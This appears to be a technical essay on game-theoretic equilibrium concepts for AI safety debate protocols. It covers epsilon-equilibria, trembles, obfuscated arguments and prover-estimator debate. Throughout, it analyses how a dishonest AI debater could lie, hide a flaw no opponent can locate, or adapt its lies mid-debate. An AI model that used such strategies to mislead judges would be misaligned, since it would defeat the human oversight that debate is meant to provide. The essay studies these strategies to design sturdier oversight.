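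Farina and Gatti note that a game may have no equilibrium that is perfect in both senses. Jean-François Mertens gave an example in which two players vote on which of them should carry out an easy task that both want done correctly. In every extensive-form perfect equilibrium, at least one player votes for the other because it fears its own slip as much as the other's, although voting for itself is never worse and sometimes better. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, describe this as the general defect of extensive-form perfection, which can select weakly dominated strategies.

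### Measuring the loss on arrival

Training won't reach any of these exactly. An approximate version must say how much a player may lose, and also when to measure the loss. Measured before play starts, a tolerance of epsilon allows a loss of up to epsilon / p at a node with reach probability p. Measured after play has arrived, the condition on the loss g is simply

g ≤ epsilon,

and p no longer appears.

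A *subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium* applies this rule within every subgame, so no player can gain more than epsilon by changing strategy, measured from the start of that subgame. With epsilon at 0.01 and payoffs from −1 to 1, Bob must plan to expose at least 99.5% of lies in the original debate, since each lie he lets through lowers his payoff by 2. Alice must plan to defend at least 99.5% of the true subclaims he challenges, including after a lie. These figures hold on both questions. On the rare question, a 0.01-Nash equilibrium did not require Bob to expose any lies, and it required Alice to defend only 25% of the true subclaims he challenged.

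Mailath and colleagues define a *contemporaneous perfect epsilon-equilibrium*, in which each player must be within epsilon of its best payoff after every history, with payoffs evaluated at the point where it would deviate. This imposes the same requirements on the debate tree, although they were concerned with delayed deviations rather than rarely reached branches. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, for any epsilon below 1, it requires players who don't randomise to defect from the first round onward.

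The unit in which a gain is measured matters, as well as when it is measured. Mailath and colleagues note that Radner also considered averaging each player's payoff over the remaining rounds, so that a gain of 1 with n rounds left counts as 1/n. In a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with epsilon at 0.01, the players could still cooperate for the first 901 rounds. Averaging would shrink gains in the same way in a debate that scores each exchange and averages the scores, but not in one with a single verdict at the end.

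When Bob can't see the flaw, there is again no separate subgame in which to test his choice. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, instead test choices using the player's information. In their *conditional epsilon-equilibrium*, a player must be within epsilon of its best payoff given any information it receives with positive probability. They note that an epsilon-Nash equilibrium can fail this test when the information is rare enough.

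This already gives a much tighter upper bound on lying. Let D be the honesty gap, as before, and let q now be the probability that Alice lies on a particular question.

1. If q is positive, Bob sometimes hears a lie on this question, so he must be within epsilon of his best reply to it. A lie therefore earns Alice at most its value under good play, plus epsilon.
2. By replacing each lie with a well-defended honest answer, Alice would gain at least D − epsilon per lie, or q × (D − epsilon) on average for this question. She may be forgoing at most epsilon.

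Hence, if D is larger than epsilon,

q ≤ epsilon / (D − epsilon).

How often the question comes up has dropped out. With D at 3/2 and epsilon at 0.01, Alice lies on at most 0.67% of the occasions when she gets the rare medicine question, whereas a 0.01-Nash equilibrium let her lie about it every time. For a question that comes up once in a million debates, with D at 0.5, holding lies to 4% took an epsilon of one hundred-millionth when we measured losses before play. Measured on arrival, about 0.019 is enough. (Both steps use the fact that debate is zero-sum, and D must still refer to replies that Bob could learn to make.)

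A conditional epsilon-equilibrium doesn't constrain play at nodes reached with probability zero, and Myerson and Reny explain why this is a problem. If Alice never lies, the equilibrium doesn't test Bob's response to a lie, even though her reason for not lying depends on that response. Myerson and Reny's *perfect conditional epsilon-equilibrium* fixes this by testing the strategies under small perturbations that eventually give every action positive probability. In the debate where Bob can't see which subclaim is false, exact subgame perfection lets him accept half of the lies. The perfect conditional version lets him accept at most 1% when epsilon is 0.01, because each acceptance lowers his payoff by at least 1.

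Myerson and Reny prove that every perfect conditional epsilon-equilibrium is also a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium. They also characterize sequential equilibrium without mentioning beliefs. In a finite game where every chance event has positive probability, strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for every epsilon above zero, there are conditional epsilon-equilibria arbitrarily close to them that give every action positive probability. This is convenient for trained systems because payoffs and frequencies can be tested without knowing what a debater believes.

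Checking one move at a time may be easier than checking whole plans. Suppose that at each of Alice's decisions, changing only that move and keeping her later plan would gain her at most delta. At her last decision, she can gain at most delta. One decision earlier, she can gain up to delta from the move there and up to delta again at the end, for a total of 2 × delta. By the same reasoning, a player with d decisions ahead can gain at most d × delta. If Alice has four decisions and no single change gains her more than 0.0025, no change of plan gains her more than 0.01. This bound grows in proportion to the number of decisions, which is mild compared with dividing by a reach probability.

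### An epsilon that isn't a tolerance

Roger Myerson also defined a different concept with a similar name, the *epsilon-perfect equilibrium*. In it, each player gives every action positive probability, but an action that isn't a best response gets at most epsilon. Epsilon limits the probability of a mistake, not how much payoff the player loses by making it.

If the same condition applies at each decision in the debate tree, a 0.01-perfect equilibrium lets Bob accept a lie 1% of the time and challenge the true subclaim another 1%. If Alice would defend the true subclaim, he loses nearly 0.04 per lie, well above the 0.01 that a subgame-perfect 0.01-equilibrium tolerates. If Bob instead had two replies to a lie, one worth 0.005 more than the other, a subgame-perfect 0.01-equilibrium would let him use the worse one every time, while a 0.01-perfect equilibrium would limit it to 1%. So neither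 condition implies the other, and McDonald and Wagner add that an epsilon-perfect equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium.

Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, describe epsilon-perfect equilibrium as a technical step towards defining trembling-hand perfection. They reject it as a numerical relaxation for games with three or more players because in some of these games every epsilon-perfect equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, and an exact one is as awkward to compute as an exact Nash equilibrium.

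Their proof also indicates how small trembles may have to be to approximate a perfect equilibrium. To guarantee that an epsilon-perfect equilibrium has all its probabilities within delta of a true perfect one, they take epsilon no larger than delta raised to the power 2^g, where g is a polynomial in the size of the game's description. If g were 10 and delta 0.1, epsilon would have to be 10^−1024. This is a sufficient condition for arbitrary games with several players, and two-player zero-sum games are much easier to handle. Still, training with 1% random moves may not land within a percent or so of a perfect equilibrium.

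### The price of trembles

Forced mistakes look like a practical way to make ordinary training cover rare branches. If every action has probability at least t, play has a positive probability of reaching every node, except those that chance never leads to. In a proof, Farina and Gatti use the fact that a sequence of n actions by one player has probability at least t^n. If reaching a node takes d moves by the two players combined, play reaches it with probability at least t^d times the probability of any chance moves on the way.

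In the worst case the probability is no higher than that. A player who loses g per visit then loses only t^d × g overall, so an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game guarantees g ≤ epsilon / t^d. To keep the loss at the node below delta, we need

epsilon < delta × t^d.

If t = 0.05 and d = 4, then t^d is 0.00000625, or one debate in 160,000. For the player to lose less than 0.01 at that node, epsilon must be below one sixteen-millionth. If the node also lies behind a question that chance draws 1% of the time, the bound on epsilon is a hundred times smaller. An evaluator who averages whole debates, with payoffs that vary by about 1, needs roughly 256 trillion debates to bring the standard error down to one sixteen-millionth.

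Larger trembles help, but they also introduce more bad moves. The table assumes four moves with two options each, one good and one bad, and a target loss of 0.01 at the deepest node.

| Minimum probability t | Reach probability of the deepest node | Epsilon must be below | Debates with at least one forced mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 in 625 | 0.000016 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.0000000625 | 18.5% |
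| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000000001 | 3.9% |

Only moves that a player wouldn't choose anyway incur this factor, so play reaches many nodes d moves deep with probability above t^d. One mistake by Alice is enough to reach Bob's response to a lie. With 5% trembles, play on the common question reaches that node in about one debate in 20, and Bob can still lose up to 0.2 per lie in a 0.01-Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game. On the rare question the bound on this loss is 20, ten times the largest possible loss, so it excludes nothing. The bound also excludes nothing on the common question at Alice's decision after she has lied and Bob has challenged the true subclaim, because reaching that decision takes two mistakes. Trembles force good play everywhere only when the players optimise exactly or very nearly so.

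The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. The forced probabilities at a decision must add up to less than 1, so if a debater can make any of 1,000 statements, they can't all have forced probabilities above 1 in 1,000. Even at 1 in 1,000 each, a specific sequence of four unplanned statements has a guaranteed probability of only 10^−12.

Myerson and Reny describe an extreme case with infinitely many options. Chance draws a number between 0 and 1, the first player sees it and names a number, and the second player sees both and names another. Each player gets 1 if all three numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose both players ignore what they see and name numbers at random. Every interval of numbers gets positive probability, but the first player matches the drawn number exactly with probability zero, so a conditional epsilon-equilibrium doesn't require the second player to respond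 to a match by naming the same number. Both players can therefore keep getting 0, even though cooperating would be easy. Similarly, random arguments of every general type in a debate may still miss the one precise objection that matters.

### Small doubts about the payoffs

Refinements assume that the players know the game exactly. A tiny doubt about the payoffs can bring back the equilibria that the refinements were meant to exclude. Suppose that, in the debate where Bob sees the flaw, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the judge's library contains forged studies supporting any subclaim Alice defends. Alice knows whether the library contains forgeries, but Bob doesn't. She lies when it does and is honest otherwise.

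If Bob hears a lie, he can now infer by Bayes' rule that the studies must be forged. Nothing he does can then earn him more than −1, so a plan to expose one lie in four is as good as any other. Alice's average payoff from lying when the studies are genuine is then 1/2, no better than honesty, so she stays honest. Everyone plays optimally at every point in the game, given correct beliefs, yet Bob now plans to expose only one lie in four, the Nash minimum, instead of every lie. A doubt of one in a million is enough to cause this change, because without it there was no reason to expect a lie.

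Honesty itself declines only slightly, because Alice lies in one extra debate in a million. But the claim that Bob will be ready if she starts lying for some other reason is now fragile.

How much a doubt matters depends on how its probability compares with that of the trembles. If Alice also lies by mistake in 5% of debates, then a lie that Bob hears comes from a debate with genuine studies about 50,000 times out of 50,001, and he has good reason to expose it. The odds get worse deeper in the tree. Suppose a node takes four mistakes to reach when the studies are genuine, but Alice and Bob always reach it when they are forged. If t is 0.05, the studies are forged in about one in seven visits to that node. If t is 0.01, they are forged in 99% of visits, and Bob has almost no incentive to play well there. Trembles in training have an actual size, unlike those in Selten's definition, so a designer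 can at least compare their probability with that of the doubt.

Mailath and colleagues address a different kind of doubt, in which the players know the payoffs but the analyst has them slightly wrong. Suppose the analyst's model gives a player 0 for one option and 0.004 for another, while the true payoffs are the other way round. Exact subgame perfection in the model selects the wrong option, but a tolerance of 0.01 keeps both. Mailath and colleagues prove that if the true payoffs are close enough to the model's, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the true game is a contemporaneous perfect epsilon-equilibrium of the model. In a debate whose only payoff is the verdict, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough if each payoff is off by at most 0.005. This protects an analysis against small errors in the judge's scoring, but not against the forged studies, which only Alice knows about and which change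 the payoff by as much as 2.

### Which mistakes should Bob expect?

The definition of trembling-hand perfection lets the analyst choose the relative sizes of the trembles, and this choice can affect which equilibrium is selected. Suppose once more that Bob can't see which subclaim is false, and that Alice slips into falsifying the first one more often than the second. Bob would like to challenge the first every time, but then Alice could win by falsifying the second. In the equilibrium of the perturbed game, he challenges the first about three times in four, and Alice falsifies the second just often enough to make the two lies equally likely. If she slips more often on the second, he challenges that one more often instead. Alice is honest in the limit whichever slips the analyst assumes, but the assumption affects which lie Bob is more likely to challenge.

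Perturbing chance can have stranger effects. In another example by Myerson and Reny, chance draws two independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 3. The first player sees only the first number and picks 1 or −1. The second player sees only that pick, then also picks 1 or −1. The first player gets 1 if the picks match and −1 if they don't, while the second player gets the second number times its own pick. Neither player learns anything about the second number, whose average is 1, so the second player should pick 1, and the first should pick 1 to match.

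But a perturbation may give a tiny probability to the event that both numbers are −1. If the first player picks 1 only in that event, the second player will infer from a 1 that the second number is −1, and will respond with −1. It will still respond to a −1 with 1. Both picks then earn the first player −1, so it has no reason to change, and gets −1 instead of 1. Perturbing the two numbers independently removes this equilibrium, so anyone who tests a protocol with artificial rare events has to check that the events don't carry information that real ones wouldn't.

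It may also be implausible to treat a lie as a slip. According to *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, treating deviations as trembles of otherwise rational players is logically consistent but may not be realistic. A trained debater that lies once may well have a systematic tendency to lie, which may also shape its later moves.

In a zero-sum debate, Bob can avoid much of this by choosing a reply that is safe against any lie. If he challenges one of the two subclaims at random with equal probability, he is guaranteed an average payoff of 0, whichever subclaim is false and whatever made Alice lie. If he instead challenges the first subclaim with probability 3/4, his average payoff is −1/2 when the second is false. Both plans can be part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, so a designer who wants the safer plan has to require that guarantee separately.

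## Does honesty in recursive debate depend on branches that are never debated?

In a recursive debate, the judge sees one line of argument and takes it as evidence about all the others. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather in February. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

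The verdict therefore rests partly on branches that nobody played, which looks like a reason to ask for subgame perfection.

Irving and colleagues treated play near the equilibrium as an open question. They hoped that both debaters would still try to be honest and convincing there, and would not mislead the judge on purpose even if they sometimes missed an argument, but they called this "far from a solid argument". They suggested adding randomness to their theoretical models to define and analyse approximately optimal play. They also expected the result to depend on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with an exposed flaw.

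Kovařík and Carey later defined a debate as promoting the truth up to an error of epsilon if, in every possible world and every Nash equilibrium, each dialogue that equilibrium play can produce ends with an answer within epsilon of the truth. Epsilon measures the error in the answer, and the equilibrium is exact. Dialogues that equilibrium play can't produce may end with any answer. Their simplest model even leaves lies about the evidence out of the game tree, because lying is a bad move if the opponent can point it out and the judge can check and punish it. This also removes the branches in which the opponent would point out a lie.

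### Honest answers without a refinement

If the honesty gap D is above zero, the first answer in an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum debate is honest without any refinement such as subgame perfection. This is because Alice lies with probability at most 2 × epsilon / D, which is zero when epsilon is zero. The result covers every question that comes up with positive probability, however rare.

It works because a Nash equilibrium already constrains the unplayed branches that Alice could enter by lying. In the debate about the number of primes below 100, the simplest way for her to get from 25 to 26 is to count one non-prime as a prime. She has 75 non-primes to choose from, and Bob has about seven halvings to find the one she chose. If she could do better than honesty by hiding the error at 91, she would switch to that lie, and the two strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium. Bob's strategy must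 therefore deal with all 75 lies, even though Alice tells none of them in equilibrium.

It needn't deal with them well. In the medicine debate, Bob had to expose only one lie in four. If h is Alice's payoff for an accepted honest answer and the other payoffs stay the same, the share f that he must expose satisfies

f ≥ (1 − h) / 2.

If h is 1/2 in the debate about primes, he could follow the error correctly through five halvings and decide the other two by coin toss.

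By the same reasoning, Alice must defend at least a share (1 + h) / 2 of the true subclaims that Bob challenges. Her minimum share and Bob's always add up to 100%, so a higher reward for honest answers lowers Bob's minimum and raises Alice's.

| Alice's payoff for an accepted honest answer | Lies Bob must expose | True subclaims Alice must defend after an honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
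| 1/2 | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Any of these, with subgame perfection | 100% | 100% |

Alice answers honestly in every row. Subgame perfection only improves how Bob would respond to lies she doesn't tell and how she would respond to challenges he may never make.

### When honesty and lying pay the same

The first row describes a debate that ends in a plain win or loss, where an honest Alice always wins. No lie can earn her more than a win, so her honesty and a plan by Bob to let every lie pass can form an exact Nash equilibrium. Under that plan, lying and honesty both earn her 1, so her payoff gives her no reason to prefer honesty.

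Alice still can't lie in equilibrium. If she started to, Bob would lose debates that he could win, so his plan would no longer be a best response. But the theorem only rules out such a pair of strategies as an equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee that anything would stop Alice from starting to lie, because her first lies wouldn't lower her payoff.

In the symmetric version that Kovařík and Carey study, both debaters choose an answer, and each scores 0 if the answers are equally good. A debater who lies against an honest opponent must then score no more than 0, so the honest debater must plan to win at least half of those debates. This version therefore requires more preparation than one in which one debater answers and the other objects.

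The losing debater faces a similar tie, which Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, discusses in the comments on his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. If the first debater has told the truth, the second can concede and lose, or lie and probably lose anyway. Demski therefore calls honesty a very weak equilibrium in zero-sum debate. A debater who lies only when it would otherwise have to concede does no worse than an honest one, and does better if its opponents sometimes fail to refute a lie.

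### When the unplayed branches matter

If people use only the first answer, an exact equilibrium is enough. Irving and colleagues planned for that case by using debates to train the systems and stopping at test time once the systems have answered. Bob then doesn't need to be able to refute lies after training, as long as Alice keeps answering as she did in training.

Branches that are never debated can matter if somebody also uses the answers to subclaims. In an exact equilibrium, the answers on the path of play are reliable. For example, if Alice correctly said there are 25 primes below 100 but split them into 14 below 50 and 11 above, Bob could win by challenging either number. But suppose she has departed from her strategy by saying 26, and Bob has challenged her count of 11 for the upper half. She must now give two numbers that add up to 11, although the true counts are six primes between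 50 and 75 and four between 75 and 100. A Nash equilibrium doesn't constrain which numbers she gives, because her strategy never leads to this point.

Subgame perfection doesn't help either. Every split loses if Bob plays well, so "nine and two" is as good for her as "six and five". If Bob sometimes challenges the wrong half by mistake, she does best to keep one half true, so trembling-hand perfection leaves her with "six and five" or "seven and four", each of which still contains a false number. A refinement makes a debater win where it can, but doesn't make it tell the truth where it has already lost. Anyone collecting facts from debate subclaims should leave out any given in defence of a false claim.

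Unplayed branches also matter when deployment reaches them. A question with probability zero in training doesn't affect either debater's payoff, so even in an exact Nash equilibrium, Alice can lie about it and Bob can accept the lie. A user may also instruct Alice to defend a false claim, which leads straight to a branch where Bob must respond to a lie.

Debaters can also tell different lies in different branches. In Irving and colleagues' test with six pixels of a handwritten digit, the liar did much better when it could adapt its lie during the debate than when it had to commit to a false digit in advance. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report a similar problem with human debaters, who made an ambiguous claim early and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy was *cross-examination*. They save a copy of the debater when it makes the claim, and the opponent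 can later question this copy, which can't fit its answers to the branch the debate has taken because it doesn't know which branch that is. Cross-examination changes the game by changing what a debater knows when it answers, whereas a refinement such as subgame perfection would only select among the equilibria of the original game.

### Writing out the whole argument

A debate protocol can also avoid recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first debater must write out every step of its reasoning. The second debater points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the amount of human judgement doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

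In one of their examples, the question is whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The first debater does a full literature review and explains why it includes or excludes each study. Suppose it excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, human raters examine only that study, and the first debater wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

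The guarantee is that if the claim is true, the first debater's prescribed strategy convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does and however much computation it uses. If the claim is false, the second debater's prescribed strategy keeps the probability that the judge accepts the claim to at most s. The definition requires c to be above 1/2 and s to be below 1/2, and when human judgement is deterministic, the honest side always wins. The guarantee therefore doesn't assume equilibrium, and an honest debater doesn't have to rely on good play by its opponent in any branch.

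This guarantee means that a winning strategy exists, but training still has to find it. The protocol helps here too, because Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Whenever the true answer is "no", Alice has to defend a false claim, so training regularly reaches Bob's refutations. Alice loses all of these debates if Bob plays well, so she would gain from any lie he would miss. In an exact Nash equilibrium, Bob must therefore expose every lie she could tell on these questions, whereas he might not have to expose any if she could choose her own answer.

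In a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, the requirement is nearly as strict if the true answer is "no" in half of all debates and Alice loses them all. Winning instead of losing is worth 2 to her, and these questions make up half of her average payoff, so no single way of lying across them can succeed more than 1% of the time. For one question that comes up once in a thousand debates, the same calculation gives no limit.

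Assigning sides has the drawback that a debater may have to lie. In Irving and colleagues' own design no debater has to, which they count as an advantage because the designers then don't explicitly train a system to deceive. For an experiment with human debaters, however, they recommended choosing the sides at random, since both people might otherwise be honest and the experiment would show little about refuting lies.

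Bob's skill also matters more after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the two systems to keep debating in deployment, without human judges. Users trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object, but his silence is informative only if he would have objected to a mistake. In the win-or-lose debate where Alice chooses her own answer, an exact Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee that he would.

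The main drawback is length. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that writes software, which would have to document how and why every piece of its code works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, points out that a trained system may have learned shortcuts that no human can judge directly. If it solves a problem in 1,000 such steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a human, the full argument has a million steps.

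Recursion would reduce this to about 2,000. Alice would write out her 1,000 steps, Bob would name the wrong one, and Alice would expand only that step. The saving depends on Bob knowing which step is wrong.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often make this impossible. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither knows which one.

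Their simplest example is again a false claim about the factors of a huge number, RSA-2048, which has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. She supports this with two subclaims, that no such factor is below some number X and that none is from X up to the square root. (If a number has such factors, at least one is no larger than its square root.) Bob can use a fast test to learn that one of the two subclaims is false, but not which one.

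If Bob could always tell which half of the range contains the smaller prime factor, he could factor the number. That factor is below 2^1024, so he would find it by choosing the correct half about 1,024 times in a row, which is what he has to do in a debate that continues down to a single number. If he guesses at each level, his chance of reaching the factor is one in 2^1024. In almost every debate he reaches some other number, the judge confirms that it isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

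No equilibrium refinement can fix this. A subgame-perfect equilibrium of the full game tree requires Bob to pick the correct half every time, which no training could teach him. If we allow only strategies he could learn, subgame perfection requires him only to do as well as he can, which is about as well as guessing. Trembles would make play reach this branch more often, so Bob would lose more often. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that limited capacity can make a game in which both players see everything behave like one with hidden information, and here the two halves might as well be in one information set for Bob.

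This changes the honesty gap D. If an accepted honest answer earns Alice 1/2 and a hidden lie earns her almost 1, D is about −1/2, and she lies in every equilibrium of the game with feasible strategies, refined or not. If an honest answer earns her 1, honesty is still better, but only by about 2/2^1024. An exact equilibrium would then be honest, but the difference would be too small for any training process to detect.

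If the judge distrusted every argument whose opponent says it has a flaw somewhere, honest arguments would lose too. Bob can support his claim that the number has factors with a proof that the fast test works, and Alice can reply that some step in his proof is wrong but that she can't tell which. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated. The judge would have to check so many steps to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one that the debate would save the judge no work.

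Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. Their debates about physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, builds on it, and repeats this many times. The debater ends up with many useful false assumptions and doesn't need to know which ones are false.

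Honest arguments about the same problems were also long. In two examples by Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater had made 20 to 30 claims, and much of the argument was still to come. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide correctly between the competing claims at the ends of the branches, and they thought this was probably unreasonable. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short or can survive a few errors, because otherwise random checking could miss its flaws.

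Later protocols therefore change Bob's task. In prover-estimator debate, he gives probabilities for the subclaims and doesn't have to find the false one. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, he only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to sample the subclaims that matter. The drawback of both is that Alice can lose with a correct argument if an error in one small part would overturn it.

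### Payoffs that are not zero-sum

In zero-sum debate, then, the honesty of the first answer depends on whether Bob can find the flaw, and refinements don't change that. Demski's essay proposes a debate in which refinements can matter because the payoffs don't sum to zero.

One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns until someone concedes or the debate ends by chance. After each turn, the judge assesses the new argument as if nobody were going to answer it. If it seems to defeat the previous argument, the debater who made it gets 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn. In Demski's example, someone has found $100, and the first debater proposes that they buy a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and gets 1 point while the first loses 2. The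 first then answers that a friend could take the kitten, and gets 1 point while the second loses 2.

The penalty is larger than the reward to make conceding attractive. Suppose the debate continues after each turn with probability c. A false rebuttal earns 1 but loses 2 if the opponent gets to refute it, so its expected payoff is 1 − 2c, which is negative if c is above 1/2. If the penalty were only 1, the expected payoff would be 1 − c, which is positive whenever c is below 1, so a debater would always gain by making a false rebuttal and hoping the debate ended before the opponent could reply. With the larger penalty, there is an equilibrium in which both debaters use only honest arguments and concede when they have none.

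It isn't the only equilibrium, and how much a refinement helps depends on whether false arguments run out. Suppose first that they do. Alice can open with a lie, Bob can make an honest objection, Alice can give a convincing but false reply, and Bob can refute that reply for good. Let c be 0.9. Alice lies and plans to use the false reply, and Bob plans to concede at every turn. If he instead objected and then refuted her reply, he would gain only

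1 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.01.

Alice can't gain by changing her strategy, since Bob never attacks her. So the two strategies form a 0.01-Nash equilibrium in which she lies in every debate. If the debate always continues until someone concedes, c is 1, Bob's gain is zero, and the equilibrium is exact.

Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium. At his last turn Bob gets 1 for refuting the false reply, so he must plan to refute it. Alice's false reply would then earn her 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so she must plan to concede instead. Bob's first objection then earns him 1, so he must object to every lie. An opening lie now loses Alice 1.8 on average, so she is honest. As in the Ultimatum game, her false reply was a threat she would have no reason to carry out if Bob played well. The honesty guarantee in this debate therefore needs a stronger concept than Nash equilibrium.

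Now suppose that every argument, honest or not, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge at first. Alice attacks whatever Bob says, and Bob always concedes. If Bob objected to a lie, he would get 1 and then probably lose 2, for an average of −0.8, so he does better by conceding. Attacking is best for Alice because Bob then concedes and she gets 1. Since both play optimally at every point in the debate, these strategies are subgame perfect, yet Alice can open with a lie without losing anything. Small trembles don't remove this equilibrium, because both debaters strictly prefer these responses.

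Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described this worst case in the comments and argued that no scoring rule that relies on the judge can then make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski agreed and added a note to the essay conceding that he had given little argument for preferring payoffs that aren't zero-sum.

Kovařík had already argued for keeping debate zero-sum, and the essay quotes his example of a debater who notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but may do better to keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused. Demski accepted that this concern applies to his own game away from the honest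 equilibrium, where the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He still hoped that honest rebuttals are easier to find than dishonest ones, so that training might reach the honest equilibrium even though the payoffs don't single it out.

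## What equilibrium do the newer debate protocols assume, and how exact must it be?

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues keep the payoffs zero-sum but no longer require Bob to find the false subclaim. In both, honesty can increase a player's payoff even when nobody knows where the flaw is, but only by a very small amount in a single debate.

### Alice bets against Bob's estimates

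Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem. The protocol has two parameters. The depth d is the number of times Alice splits a claim, and rho measures how sensitive her arguments may be to errors. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, without relying on her answer, gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice receives 1/rho^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
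2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or she declines to bet. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. Random draws with these probabilities mark each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule combines the marks into a verdict on the claim (1 for true, 0 for false). If Alice bet "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she bet "too high", she receives the negative of this.
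4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After d splits, Alice bets one last time, and the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's, and the stakes grow by a factor of rho each round. With rho at 4 and a depth of 5, Alice can earn 1/4096 for her answer. The stakes rise from 1/1024 in the first of the five splitting rounds to 1/4 in the last, and reach 1 when the judge decides.

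On average, a bet makes money only if Bob's new probabilities contradict his old one, or the judge contradicts him, in the direction Alice predicted.

### How many errors an argument can survive

An argument is *rho-stable* if a small error of at most e in each of Bob's probabilities for the subclaims causes an error of at most rho × e in the probability they imply for the claim.

Suppose a claim holds if more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 of them do. The claim is false only if at least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, don't support it. Bob can therefore make the claim look certainly false by giving each of the 60 studies a 3/4 probability of supporting it, correlated so that exactly 15 of them always fail to. He can't do this with smaller errors, because the probabilities must average 3/4 or less across the 60 studies. An error of 1/4 per study becomes an error of 1 about the claim,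 so rho is 4. Rho is about the same whenever two-thirds of the studies support a claim that needs a majority.

If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error overturns it and rho is 50. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a rho of 100.

The original version of the paper used a stricter condition that required errors to shrink from each level to the next. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that, under this condition, 90% confidence in each subclaim should justify perhaps 95% confidence in the claim. The revised condition lets errors grow, as long as the stakes grow as fast.

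A debate with one split shows why the stakes have to grow. With rho at 4, Alice can earn 1/16 for her answer, the stake for the split is 1/4 and the final stake is 1. The claim about the 90 studies is true, and Alice says so, but Bob gives it a probability of 0, which saves him 1/16. Alice bets "too low" and lists the studies. If Bob now gives honest probabilities, the verdict is "true" and he pays her 1/4. If he instead gives each supporting study 3/4, the verdict is "false" and he pays nothing yet. Alice then picks one of those studies and bets "too low" again, the judge confirms that it supports the claim, and Bob pays 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Either way, lying leaves him 3/16 worse off. If all the stakes were 1, he would save 1 by lying at the start and could pay back only 1/4 by giving each study 3/4.

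At a depth of 5, Bob can dilute his lie five times, until his error on the subclaim the judge sees is only 1/1024. He still loses 1/1024 to Alice on average, four times what he saved at the start.

Alice can lose most of her reward for a correct argument. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 steps, all of which must hold. Bob can call the claim certainly false and give each step a probability of 0.99. In a debate with one split and the same stakes, Alice then earns about 0.01 instead of 1/16. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that voting over many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If it isn't, a false claim can appear well supported.

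### What Bob does when nobody can find the flaw

Now suppose the claim with 100 steps is false, and both debaters know that exactly one step is wrong but not which one. In the older debates Bob would have to guess. Here he gives the claim a probability of 0, gives each step a probability of 0.99 and arranges the draws so that exactly one step fails. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice can't profit from the split. If she picks a step and bets "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of 0. She also gets nothing for her answer, because it never matches Bob's draw.

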